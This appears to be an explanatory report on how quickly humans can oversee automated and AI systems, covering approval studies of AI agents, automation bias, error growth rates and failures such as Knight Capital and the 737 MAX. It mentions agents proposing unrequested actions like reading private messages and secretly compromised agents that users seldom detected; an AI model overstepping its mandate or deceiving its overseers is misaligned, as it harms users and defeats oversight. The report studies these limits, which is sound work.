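In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks from typing to memory and estimated that people perform them at roughly 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. In typing, for example, it counts which key someone presses but not how hard they press it.

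A fast typist produces about 10 bits of information a second. The typist enters about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit, because a reader who knows the preceding text can often guess the next letter.

The result of the calculation depends on how predictable the analyst considers the text to be. If every letter were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, and the same keystrokes would amount to 47 bits a second. The estimate also leaves out nearly everything the body does to type, such as keeping its balance and adjusting the force of each finger, much of which is fast and automatic. Tasks also differ enough that 10 bits a second can only be an order-of-magnitude estimate. Reading at 238 words a minute, for example, comes to more than 20 bits a second if each character again carries one bit.

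The estimate is even less useful for measuring oversight. A decision to approve or reject carries at most one bit, so a person who handled 10 bits a second could make ten such decisions a second. Nobody can do that while considering what they are approving. An overseer may think for five minutes before giving a one-bit answer, and an information rate based on the answer does not measure the thinking.

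### How people approve an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93 per cent of these requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions. Most requests may deserve approval, so these figures don't show whether people are careless. To find out, researchers have to include requests that should be refused.

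In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no background in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds on each. They blocked 60 per cent of the unrequested actions and allowed 94 per cent of the requested ones.

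People spend longer looking at a request when they are shown more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which seems harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent filled it with raw invoice data several steps earlier. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

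| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Reviewers who saw only a short description approved more than half of the forbidden requests. More time would not have helped them much, because the evidence was not on their screens. Reviewers with the full log caught two thirds of the forbidden requests but took more than twice as long. Arranging the same facts around the combined effect seemed to save time and reduce mistakes, but after statistical adjustment the difference in mistakes could still have been due to chance.

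A reviewer who spends 39 seconds on each request can judge about 93 an hour. The payment agent from earlier submits 600 an hour, so keeping up with it would take seven reviewers, who would still let many bad payments through. A single reviewer would have six seconds for each payment, less than Yan's participants spent on an average request.

Real reviewers may do worse than these volunteers. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were forbidden, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Someone who has approved 500 harmless requests in a row has much less reason to. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on reviewing the details because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

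*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

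Even attentive reviewers disagree about what counts as a fault. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement when reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not. In Yan's study, 88 per cent of the people who had to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport, unasked, to confirm a flight. Many people may have found the call helpful. Some of the "missed" actions in such experiments are differences of opinion, so reviewers may catch a larger share of the faults that everyone would recognise.

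People do much worse when an attacker hides the fault. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised, and only 8.6 per cent noticed the deception.

Setting rules beforehand may save people little time during the work if they use the rules to postpone decisions. Yan tested this with another 35 people, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them while the assistant was working. They blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, a smaller share than people with no rules blocked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. Yan assigned some of these participants to the group after the random assignment had ended, which makes the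 comparison with people who had no rules less reliable.

### Automation bias

People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two of the functions were correct, two had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and two had a silent fault that the check did not detect.

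The participants knew that passing the check did not guarantee correct code. They could read the code, try it on their own examples, question the agent or make changes themselves. But they fixed only 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent faults with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found and fixed the hidden fault, even though each task involved only one short function. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they did not fix it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not prove that five more minutes of checking would have been enough.

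Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

A recent visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task in which the check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

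The experiment had no group that reviewed the same code without an agent or a passed check, so it cannot distinguish faults people missed because they trusted the machine from faults that were hard to find. The catch rate ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest, so difficulty had a large effect.

### Stopping, correcting and approving

A person can press a stop button knowing only that something may be wrong. Correcting the fault requires knowing what is wrong and how to fix it, which is why correction took the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study ten minutes. Informed approval requires a similar understanding, but the system waits for the approval.

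Stopping a system before understanding the fault can lead to needless stops. Suppose one reading in a thousand shows a real fault, and a person also stops the system by mistake on 1 per cent of normal readings. That makes about ten needless stops for each fault. Overseers who have to explain each needless stop will start to check before they press the button, which brings back the delay that stopping early was meant to avoid. Stopping also does not help when the stopped system would itself be dangerous, such as an aircraft in flight.

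The difference between stopping and correcting also determines how quickly an error may grow. By the doubling-time condition from the tracking experiments, a person who keeps correcting an error can contain it only if it takes longer to double than 0.69 times the person's delay. For a single stop, the condition is different. If *T* is the oversight time and *d* the doubling time, the error doubles *T*/*d* times before the stop takes effect. The stop comes in time if

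starting error × 2^(T/d) < error that does irreversible harm.

The table applies both conditions to four oversight times. The last column assumes that harm becomes irreversible once the error reaches 1,000 times its starting size, which takes about ten doublings.

| Oversight time | Example | Repeated correction fails if the error doubles in less than | A single stop is too late if the error doubles in less than |
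|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | Expected signal, one response | 0.14 s | 0.02 s |
| 3 s | Driver taking over after an alarm | 2.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 5 min | Reviewer reading an agent's log | 3.5 min | 30 s |
| 1 day | Daily review | 17 h | 2.4 h |

With this margin, a person can stop an error that grows about seven times as fast as one they could contain by correction, but they still need to act quickly. Someone who takes five minutes because they read the log first cannot stop an error that doubles every ten seconds. If they instead act on an alarm within three seconds, the error will not yet have doubled.

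The figures in both columns apply only if the error grows exponentially from the start, and many errors do not. An agent that sends wrong payments at a steady rate does twice as much damage in twice the time, and one that deletes the only copy of a file does all its damage at once. The doubling time is meaningless for such faults, and only the time to irreversible harm matters.

The correction column also assumes that a person's delay is constant and that they always respond in proportion to the error. Allen and Jex's subjects were less consistent, and they lost control when the error's doubling time was about equal to their delay. They were steering by hand with delays of a fraction of a second, so people who correct a system every few minutes may need a larger or smaller margin between delay and doubling time.

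Whether a reviewer can stop an error in time depends just as much on when it becomes visible. If nobody can see the error until it has grown to 100 times its starting size, the harm becomes irreversible once it grows another tenfold, which takes a little over three doublings. A reviewer who needs five minutes from that moment can stop the error in time only if it takes longer than about 90 seconds to double, compared with 30 seconds if it is visible from the start.

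## How fast do AI systems act, and how fast do their errors grow?

Whether five minutes is quick enough to stop a fault depends on the system, and a system's advertised speed is a poor guide. A figure such as "200 times a second" usually describes how often the system computes something new, which can be far more often than it acts on the world. A household robot may compute 800 sets of joint positions while it puts one plate away. Four speeds can differ widely in the same machine: how often it computes, how often it acts, how fast an error grows, and how soon the harm becomes irreversible.

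The test for meaningful oversight compares oversight time with time to irreversible harm, so the harm clock is the only one of these clocks it uses. The error clock still matters because it often determines the harm clock, for example when damage becomes permanent after an error has doubled ten times. A faster computing clock does not necessarily bring harm sooner. A faulty heating controller does not overheat a house any sooner by reading the temperature a thousand times as often.

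The action clock matters when each wrong act adds a little damage. If a system acts *r* times an hour, each wrong act costs *h*, and the most people can afford to lose is *H*, then a system that gets every act wrong leaves them

time to irreversible harm = H / (r × h) hours.

Doubling the rate halves this time. But if a single wrong act can do as much harm as *H*, the harm can reach *H* with the first wrong act, however slowly the system works.

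### Robots compute faster than they act

Many recent robots pair a slow planning model with a fast movement model. In Figure's *Helix*, from February 2025, the slow model interprets camera images and spoken or written instructions 7 to 9 times a second. The fast model, about a ninetieth of its size, sends positions to the robot's upper body 200 times a second, or 22 to 29 times for each update from the slow model. The humanoid design in *LeVERB* (2025) runs its slow model 10 times a second and its fast model 50 times a second, and the one in *NebulaVLA* (2026) runs them at about 10 and 20.

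Between updates, the fast part of the model works from an interpretation of the scene that may be out of date. *Leap-VLA* (2026) points out that earlier designs ignore the age of this interpretation, and proposes measuring that age and passing it to the fast part.

A system can also issue commands quickly but react slowly. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a large model that runs in a data centre and a small one that runs on the robot. Together they need about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a batch of movements, which the robot then carries out at 50 a second. The robot therefore makes about a dozen movements before it can respond to a change in the scene, which makes its reactions about as slow as a person's.

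An ordinary robot arm in *vla.cpp* (2026) was slower still. It carried out 25 movements at 20 a second, then waited for the next batch. The wait lasted between 0.11 and 3.65 seconds, depending on the computer, so the arm averaged 17.7 movements a second with the shortest wait and 5.0 with the longest. Since each batch took 1.25 seconds, the arm acted on a new camera image once every 1.4 to 4.9 seconds. If someone moved a cup it was reaching for, it could spend more than a second reaching for the old position.

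The actions that matter to a person happen less often than any of these commands. Figure reports that a humanoid running its newer control system, Helix 02, completed 61 actions, such as carrying and stacking dishes, in a four-minute kitchen task, or about one every four seconds. Over those four minutes, the layer that keeps the robot balanced would have sent about 240,000 sets of motor commands.

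### Errors that outrun a reaction

A racing drone leaves much less time to correct an error. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its camera took 90 images a second, and a small neural network sent commands to the motors 500 times a second. The drone reached 28 metres a second and, in its fastest run, passed a gate about every 0.8 seconds. The gates were 1.5 metres wide, so at top speed a heading error of five degrees would carry the drone from the middle of a gate to its edge in 0.3 seconds.

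On one flight, electrical interference spoiled three quarters of the images. The drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next. At top speed, the drone covers 25 metres in 0.9 seconds. An alert person might have pressed a button in that time, but would first have had to know that the images were bad.

People have slightly longer to react in cars. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) with 0.8 metres to spare on each side of its lane. A steering fault that points it one degree off course moves it sideways at about half a metre a second, so it crosses the line after 1.5 seconds. Drivers take about twice as long, on average, to resume control after an alarm. Whether crossing the line causes harm depends on what is in the next lane.

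Errors grow fastest in fusion plasma. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas, or plasma, in place. A tall, narrow plasma keeps its heat better but tends to slide up or down, and it speeds up as it slides. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) described the first magnetic controller for tokamak plasma that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. On a real tokamak in Switzerland, the controller set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

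The controller stabilised plasmas with growth rates from 150 to more than 1,400 per second. An uncorrected error would double in 4.6 milliseconds at the lower rate and 0.5 milliseconds at the higher. At the higher rate, a displacement of one millimetre would grow to about 25 centimetres in four milliseconds, or eight doublings, unless the plasma hit the wall first. Contact with the wall cools the plasma and may damage the machine, according to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*. In the critical tracking task, a person with a delay of 0.2 seconds loses control at a growth rate of about 3.3 per second. The higher plasma rate is more than 400 times that.

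Learned controllers have since spread to other tokamaks. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work for machines in the United States and China. *Praxist* (2026) describes a simulated tokamak in which the error doubles in about 1.5 milliseconds, and a controller has about three chances to correct it in that time. The simulation's growth rates are matched to measurements on a British tokamak.

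Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, tested a reinforcement learning controller on a tokamak in China. In seven representative experiments, the plasma's average distance from its target height was typically 1 to 5 millimetres. In their simulation, the controller could compute faster than it could act, because it calculated a voltage every 0.1 milliseconds but the power supply could change the voltage only every 0.5 milliseconds.

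In an earlier series of 251 experiments on this machine, 95 ended with a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical movement, which can put severe loads on the structure, caused 77 per cent of these losses. The losses occurred under the usual controller and were one reason for developing a new one. In Xing and colleagues' tests, the learned controller ran only for set periods, and the usual one ran the rest of the time. In one experiment, the people in charge had made all their decisions before the period began, and it lasted 0.2 seconds, about as long as a person needs to react to a light.

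In missile defence, the time until harm depends on how far away the missile is when radar detects it and how fast it flies. Because the Earth curves, a ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second arrives about 90 seconds later, and one at 900 metres a second about 30 seconds later. Faster computers leave more of this time for a person to decide, but they can't lengthen it. After a mistaken launch, the time until harm is the interceptor's flight time, which may be only a few seconds.

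Electronic trading programs can react very fast, but their losses may build up more slowly. The fastest programs respond to a new price within millionths of a second. A faulty program that sends 1,000 bad orders a second and loses $10 on each would take 100 seconds to lose $1 million. Someone who stops it after ten seconds prevents $900,000 of that loss, but completed trades are usually binding, so the first $100,000 is probably gone.

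### Agents that write code and call tools

Language-model agents are slow compared with any of these machines. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. The agents made 432,510 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, in 2,783 hours of running time, or about one every 23 seconds.

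The pace varies widely around the average, so a person watching an agent would see bursts of quick actions separated by long waits. An agent works in steps, and in each step the model writes some text and usually calls one tool. Typically, the model took about five seconds to write its part of a step and the tool took a tenth of a second to run. The mean step lasted about 28 seconds because a few tool calls ran for minutes or hours. Calls longer than a minute made up 4 per cent of tool calls but 85 per cent of the time spent on tools.

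Faster models would speed up agents, but it is uncertain by how much. Tools such as test suites would still take as long as before, so the gain depends on the model's share of the running time. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model accounted for 71 to 98 per cent of the running time on benchmark tasks, so a model ten times as fast would make the agent about three to eight times as fast. In Zhu and colleagues' logs of real work, the model accounted for only 41 per cent, so the same improvement would make the agents about 1.6 times as fast.

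An agent's "time horizon", a measure popularised by the evaluation group METR, is different from any of these speeds. It is the length of task the agent can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contrasts METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with how long Claude Code works before it stops or someone interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Newer models have much longer time horizons, but we can't tell from this alone how quickly someone must react to their mistakes.

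The same work gives a rough guide to the harm clock, reporting that 0.8 per cent of a sample of nearly a million tool calls through Anthropic's public service appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated. The figure also doesn't show how many of the irreversible actions were mistakes.

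The table compares these systems. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the examples above, and a dash means no general figure is available.

| System | Computes | Acts on the world | Error grows | Harm becomes irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired robot models (Figure, *LeVERB*, *NebulaVLA*) | plans 7–10 times a second, moves 20–200 | depends on the task | depends on the task | depends on the task |
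| Humanoid running Helix 02 (Figure) | 200 and 1,000 times a second | every 4 s in a kitchen* | depends on the task | depends on the task |
| Racing drone (Bahnam and colleagues) | 500 times a second | a gate every 0.8 s* | 0.75 m off course in 0.3 s* | on impact, about 1 s after losing its images* |
| Automated car | – | steers continuously | 0.5 m a second* | possibly on leaving the lane, after 1.5 s* |
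| Plasma, 2022 (Degrave and colleagues) | 10,000 times a second | 10,000 times a second | doubles in 0.5–4.6 ms* | possibly within milliseconds* |
| Plasma, 2026, simulated (Xing and colleagues) | 10,000 times a second | 2,000 times a second | – | – |
| Electronic trading | within millionths of a second | 1,000 orders a second* | $10,000 a second* | usually at each trade |
| Missile defence | – | one launch at a time | – | 30–90 s after detection* |
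| Coding agent (Zhu and colleagues) | 34–47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second | 155 times an hour* | steadily or all at once | at once for some actions |

The coding agent can be harder to oversee than the humanoid, even though the humanoid's computing rate is much higher, because the agent's errors can cause harm more quickly.

### A fast arm and a slow agent

Suppose a robot arm receives 500 commands a second, but a separate device limits it to 0.25 metres a second and to a force too weak to injure anyone. If the arm starts moving by mistake towards a person one metre away, it takes four seconds to reach them. A supervisor with a hand on the stop button who takes two seconds to notice the error and press the button will stop the arm about halfway.

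Without the speed limit, an arm moving at 2 metres a second would cover the same distance in half a second. It would also hit harder, because the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed. Ten kilograms moving at 0.25 metres a second carry about 0.3 joules, compared with 20 joules at 2 metres a second. With both limits in place, the arm may give only a harmless push even if its supervisor reacts too late. Raising the command rate from 500 to 5,000 a second would not make the arm move faster or hit harder.

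The limits have to suit what the arm is holding, though. If it lets go of a glass one metre above the floor, the glass lands in 0.45 seconds, however slowly the arm was moving. Such a fault is realistic, since in 80 trials in *vla.cpp* where the arm had to move a cup to a basket, every failure happened when it released the cup. Limiting the arm's force also gives little protection against a blade or a hot liquid.

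A coding agent that acts once every few seconds might mistake the only copy of a company's invoices for temporary files and write a command to delete them. At the typical speeds in Zhu and colleagues' logs, the model would take five seconds to write the command, and the computer would carry it out in a tenth of a second. To prevent the deletion, someone on the loop would have to understand the command and stop it within a tenth of a second of the model finishing it. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took 16 to 39 seconds to judge such requests.

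Slowing this agent to one action an hour would help only if someone used the hour to inspect the next command. Requiring approval would also help, though it would add delay. A backup kept for 30 days would give someone that long to notice the mistake and undo it.

### Many agents at once

An overseer may have enough time for each action and still have too many actions to review. Volume is separate from speed, because a hundred slow agents produce as many actions as one agent a hundred times as fast. The number of people needed to review every action is

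reviewers = agents × actions per hour × seconds per review / 3,600.

The table uses a rate of 155 actions an hour. The 8-second review time comes from Yan's study, and the 39-second time comes from the reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study who had a full log.

| Agents running continuously | Reviewers needed at 8 s per action | Reviewers needed at 39 s per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
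| 10 | 3.4 | 17 |
| 100 | 34 | 168 |

Checking only an agent's finished work can still keep one person busy nearly full time. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' logs completed about 14 requests per hour of running time. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, people spent 233 seconds on an ordinary record. At that pace, checking one agent's results would take about 54 minutes for each hour it ran, assuming the reviewer never paused.

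A developer with one agent rarely faces this load, because the agent is often idle. Zhu and colleagues found that agents spent 92 per cent of session time waiting for the user, much of it in sessions that people had left open for hours or days. Developers face the load when several agents run at the same time or when agents continue without waiting for anyone.

A provider would have far more actions to review than a single user. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions of one coding agent in a single day. If these sessions averaged about 101 tool calls each, as in Zhu and colleagues' logs, the total would be 3.6 million. Reviewing each call for 39 seconds would take about 4,800 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing only the 0.8 per cent that appear irreversible would take about 40 people, if those calls could be identified reliably. These estimates are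 rough because the three datasets describe different users, and the developers in Zhu and colleagues' logs may have used their agents unusually heavily.

In practice, people cope by delegating. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction to Claude Code sets off about ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* says that some users habitually approve everything automatically because they might otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

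As users of Claude Code gain experience, they shift from approving each action to supervising and intervening when needed. By their 750th session, they let it run without approval in more than 40 per cent of sessions, twice the share among new users. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which may be right. But the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply technical details or corrections and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, so the interruptions are weak evidence that users would catch a dangerous action in time.

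Other evidence suggests less scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had little to examine afterwards. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people reviewing agent-written code. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65 per cent became more lenient.

When many agents share a fault, their combined volume of actions also shortens the time before the harm becomes permanent. Suppose a faulty update makes every action wrong, and a company can absorb 100 wrong actions before the damage is permanent. One agent making 155 actions an hour reaches that point after 39 minutes. A hundred agents with the same update, each working at the same speed, together reach it in 23 seconds. A supervisor who needs five minutes to read a log could stop the single agent in time, but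 not the hundred.

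## Which human limit was reached when fast automation failed?

Official reports on several failures of fast automation give timings that can be compared with the time people had to intervene. The failures range from a market fall that took half a second to a false police tip that took about two months to come to light. The relevant facts in each case are how fast the system acted, when anyone could first have seen the fault, when someone did, when it ended and what harm it did. Faster human reactions would have helped in very few of these cases.

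### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. The regulators' timeline, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), starts at 2:32 p.m., when a fund company set a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling target was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

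Trading volume was a poor guide because it also rises when fast traders sell the same contracts to one another. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, fast firms traded over 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds. By 2:45:28 the price had dropped 5.1 per cent, and the orders waiting to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their morning level.

The last part of the fall was by far the steepest. Terrence Duffy, chairman of the company that runs the exchange, told Congress that the price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in roughly half a second, as one automatic sell order pushed it low enough to trigger another (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

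Nobody could have stopped the fall by hand in that half second, since choosing between several responses takes at least that long. A trader would also have had to judge whether the fall reflected bad news or just a shortage of buyers. Even the five-second pause was too short for most people to work that out, but it gave traders and programs time to place new orders.

Duffy was praising his own company's safeguard, and the price might have recovered without it. His comparison with the stock market is still informative, because shares had no such pause and some kept falling for minutes after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled those trades, so much of the most extreme harm was reversible.

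The sell program's design was the first problem, and human speed became a limit only at the end. The fund company had 13 minutes before the steepest fall in which it could have stopped the program or given it a price limit. FOW reports that the program ran until 2:51, when the market was rising. Older safeguards did not help, because at that time of day they halted trading only after a 20 per cent fall, and the main share index fell by just under 10 per cent. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

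### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012, its software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost more than $460 million. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, a US market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

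In the days before, a technician had copied new code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the old program's switch, so customer orders that morning turned on the old program there. A change in 2005 had left it unable to detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading.

The first signs appeared at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old program in an error message. Nobody had set these emails up as alarms, and staff did not usually read them.

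At the opening, senior staff noticed large holdings building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the holdings came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. While the system kept trading, technicians tried to repair it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program there as well.

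If the loss had built up evenly, reacting a fifth of a second faster would have saved about $34,000, while disconnecting the system five minutes after the opening would have saved roughly $400 million. The SEC found that technicians lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a faulty system. They were limited by their understanding and authority, and the system's design made the problem worse because exceeding the account's limit did not stop the trading.

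Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to set its prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it hit two allied aircraft, killing three people.

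The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly by answering a coded radio query, had probably lost power without warning the aircrew.

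Patriot's rules for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to match them. The Patriot crew had little outside information because their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had also been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, and this might have saved the two men aboard.

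After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* that they left the computers in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. This put a person back in the loop, in the terms used for AI oversight, because nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

The arrangement failed within days. Electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready, without intending to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The officer either did not know the order would trigger a launch or forgot under pressure.

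Accounts of what the operators saw differ slightly. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's finding that people at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley thinks the crew fired at a track that matched no real object, and the interceptor then found the aircraft with its own sensor. On either account, the people at the three posts were not independent checks, because they all accepted the same mistaken picture.

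An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had followed their training. The general who asked for a review of the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the general also worried about unwarranted trust in automation.

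The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, blamed the Patriot shootdowns on poor identification equipment, weak links between air-defence systems and a largely automatic way of operating. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, uses the shootdowns as one of its four cases and examines earlier causes in how armed forces buy and develop software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

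The 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that could tilt the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor, so a faulty reading could set it off. It tilted the tail by 0.27 degrees a second for up to about nine seconds. Pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within four seconds. In that time the tail would tilt by about 1.1 degrees, compared with 2.5 degrees in a full activation. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

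The pilots in the accidents also faced conditions that Boeing's simulator tests had left out. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out in 2019 that the faulty sensor set off several other alarms, including a violent shaking of the control column. The pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

On 29 October 2018, the captain of a Lion Air flight from Jakarta countered MCAS more than 20 times, roughly once every 15 to 20 seconds. That is about 0.06 Hz, a tenth of the frequency at which Elkind's subjects still tracked well. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. The captain's manual corrections had kept pace with MCAS, but the flight manual did not describe the system, and neither pilot used the two switches that would have cut off the tail's motor.

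Boeing issued a bulletin after this crash, and the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019 did use the switches to cut off the motor, about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then the tail was badly tilted and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back with the manual wheel. They apparently switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

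An earlier cut-off might have saved the second aircraft. Flicking the switches takes about a second, so the pilots must have spent most of the 35 seconds recognising the fault among the other alarms, trying to correct it and agreeing what to do. Boeing might have seen that the design was unsafe if it had assumed realistic response times for pilots, but only a different design could have stopped one bad sensor from repeatedly pushing the nose down.

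### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's final report, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

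The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. The car warned her 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took hold of the steering wheel about 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The warning could achieve little. At about 70 km/h, with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 27 metres to stop, so the brakes had to come on at least 1.4 seconds before the impact. A driver who took the average three seconds to take over would have needed an alarm 4.4 seconds before the impact. The sensors had detected Herzberg by then, but the software had not determined that she was in danger.

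Faster braking could still have reduced the harm. The impact speed was about 63 km/h. If the car had braked by itself as soon as it recognised the danger, it would have slowed to roughly 26 km/h. If it had instead sounded an alarm at that moment, an operator with a foot on the brake and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds could have slowed it to about 37 km/h.

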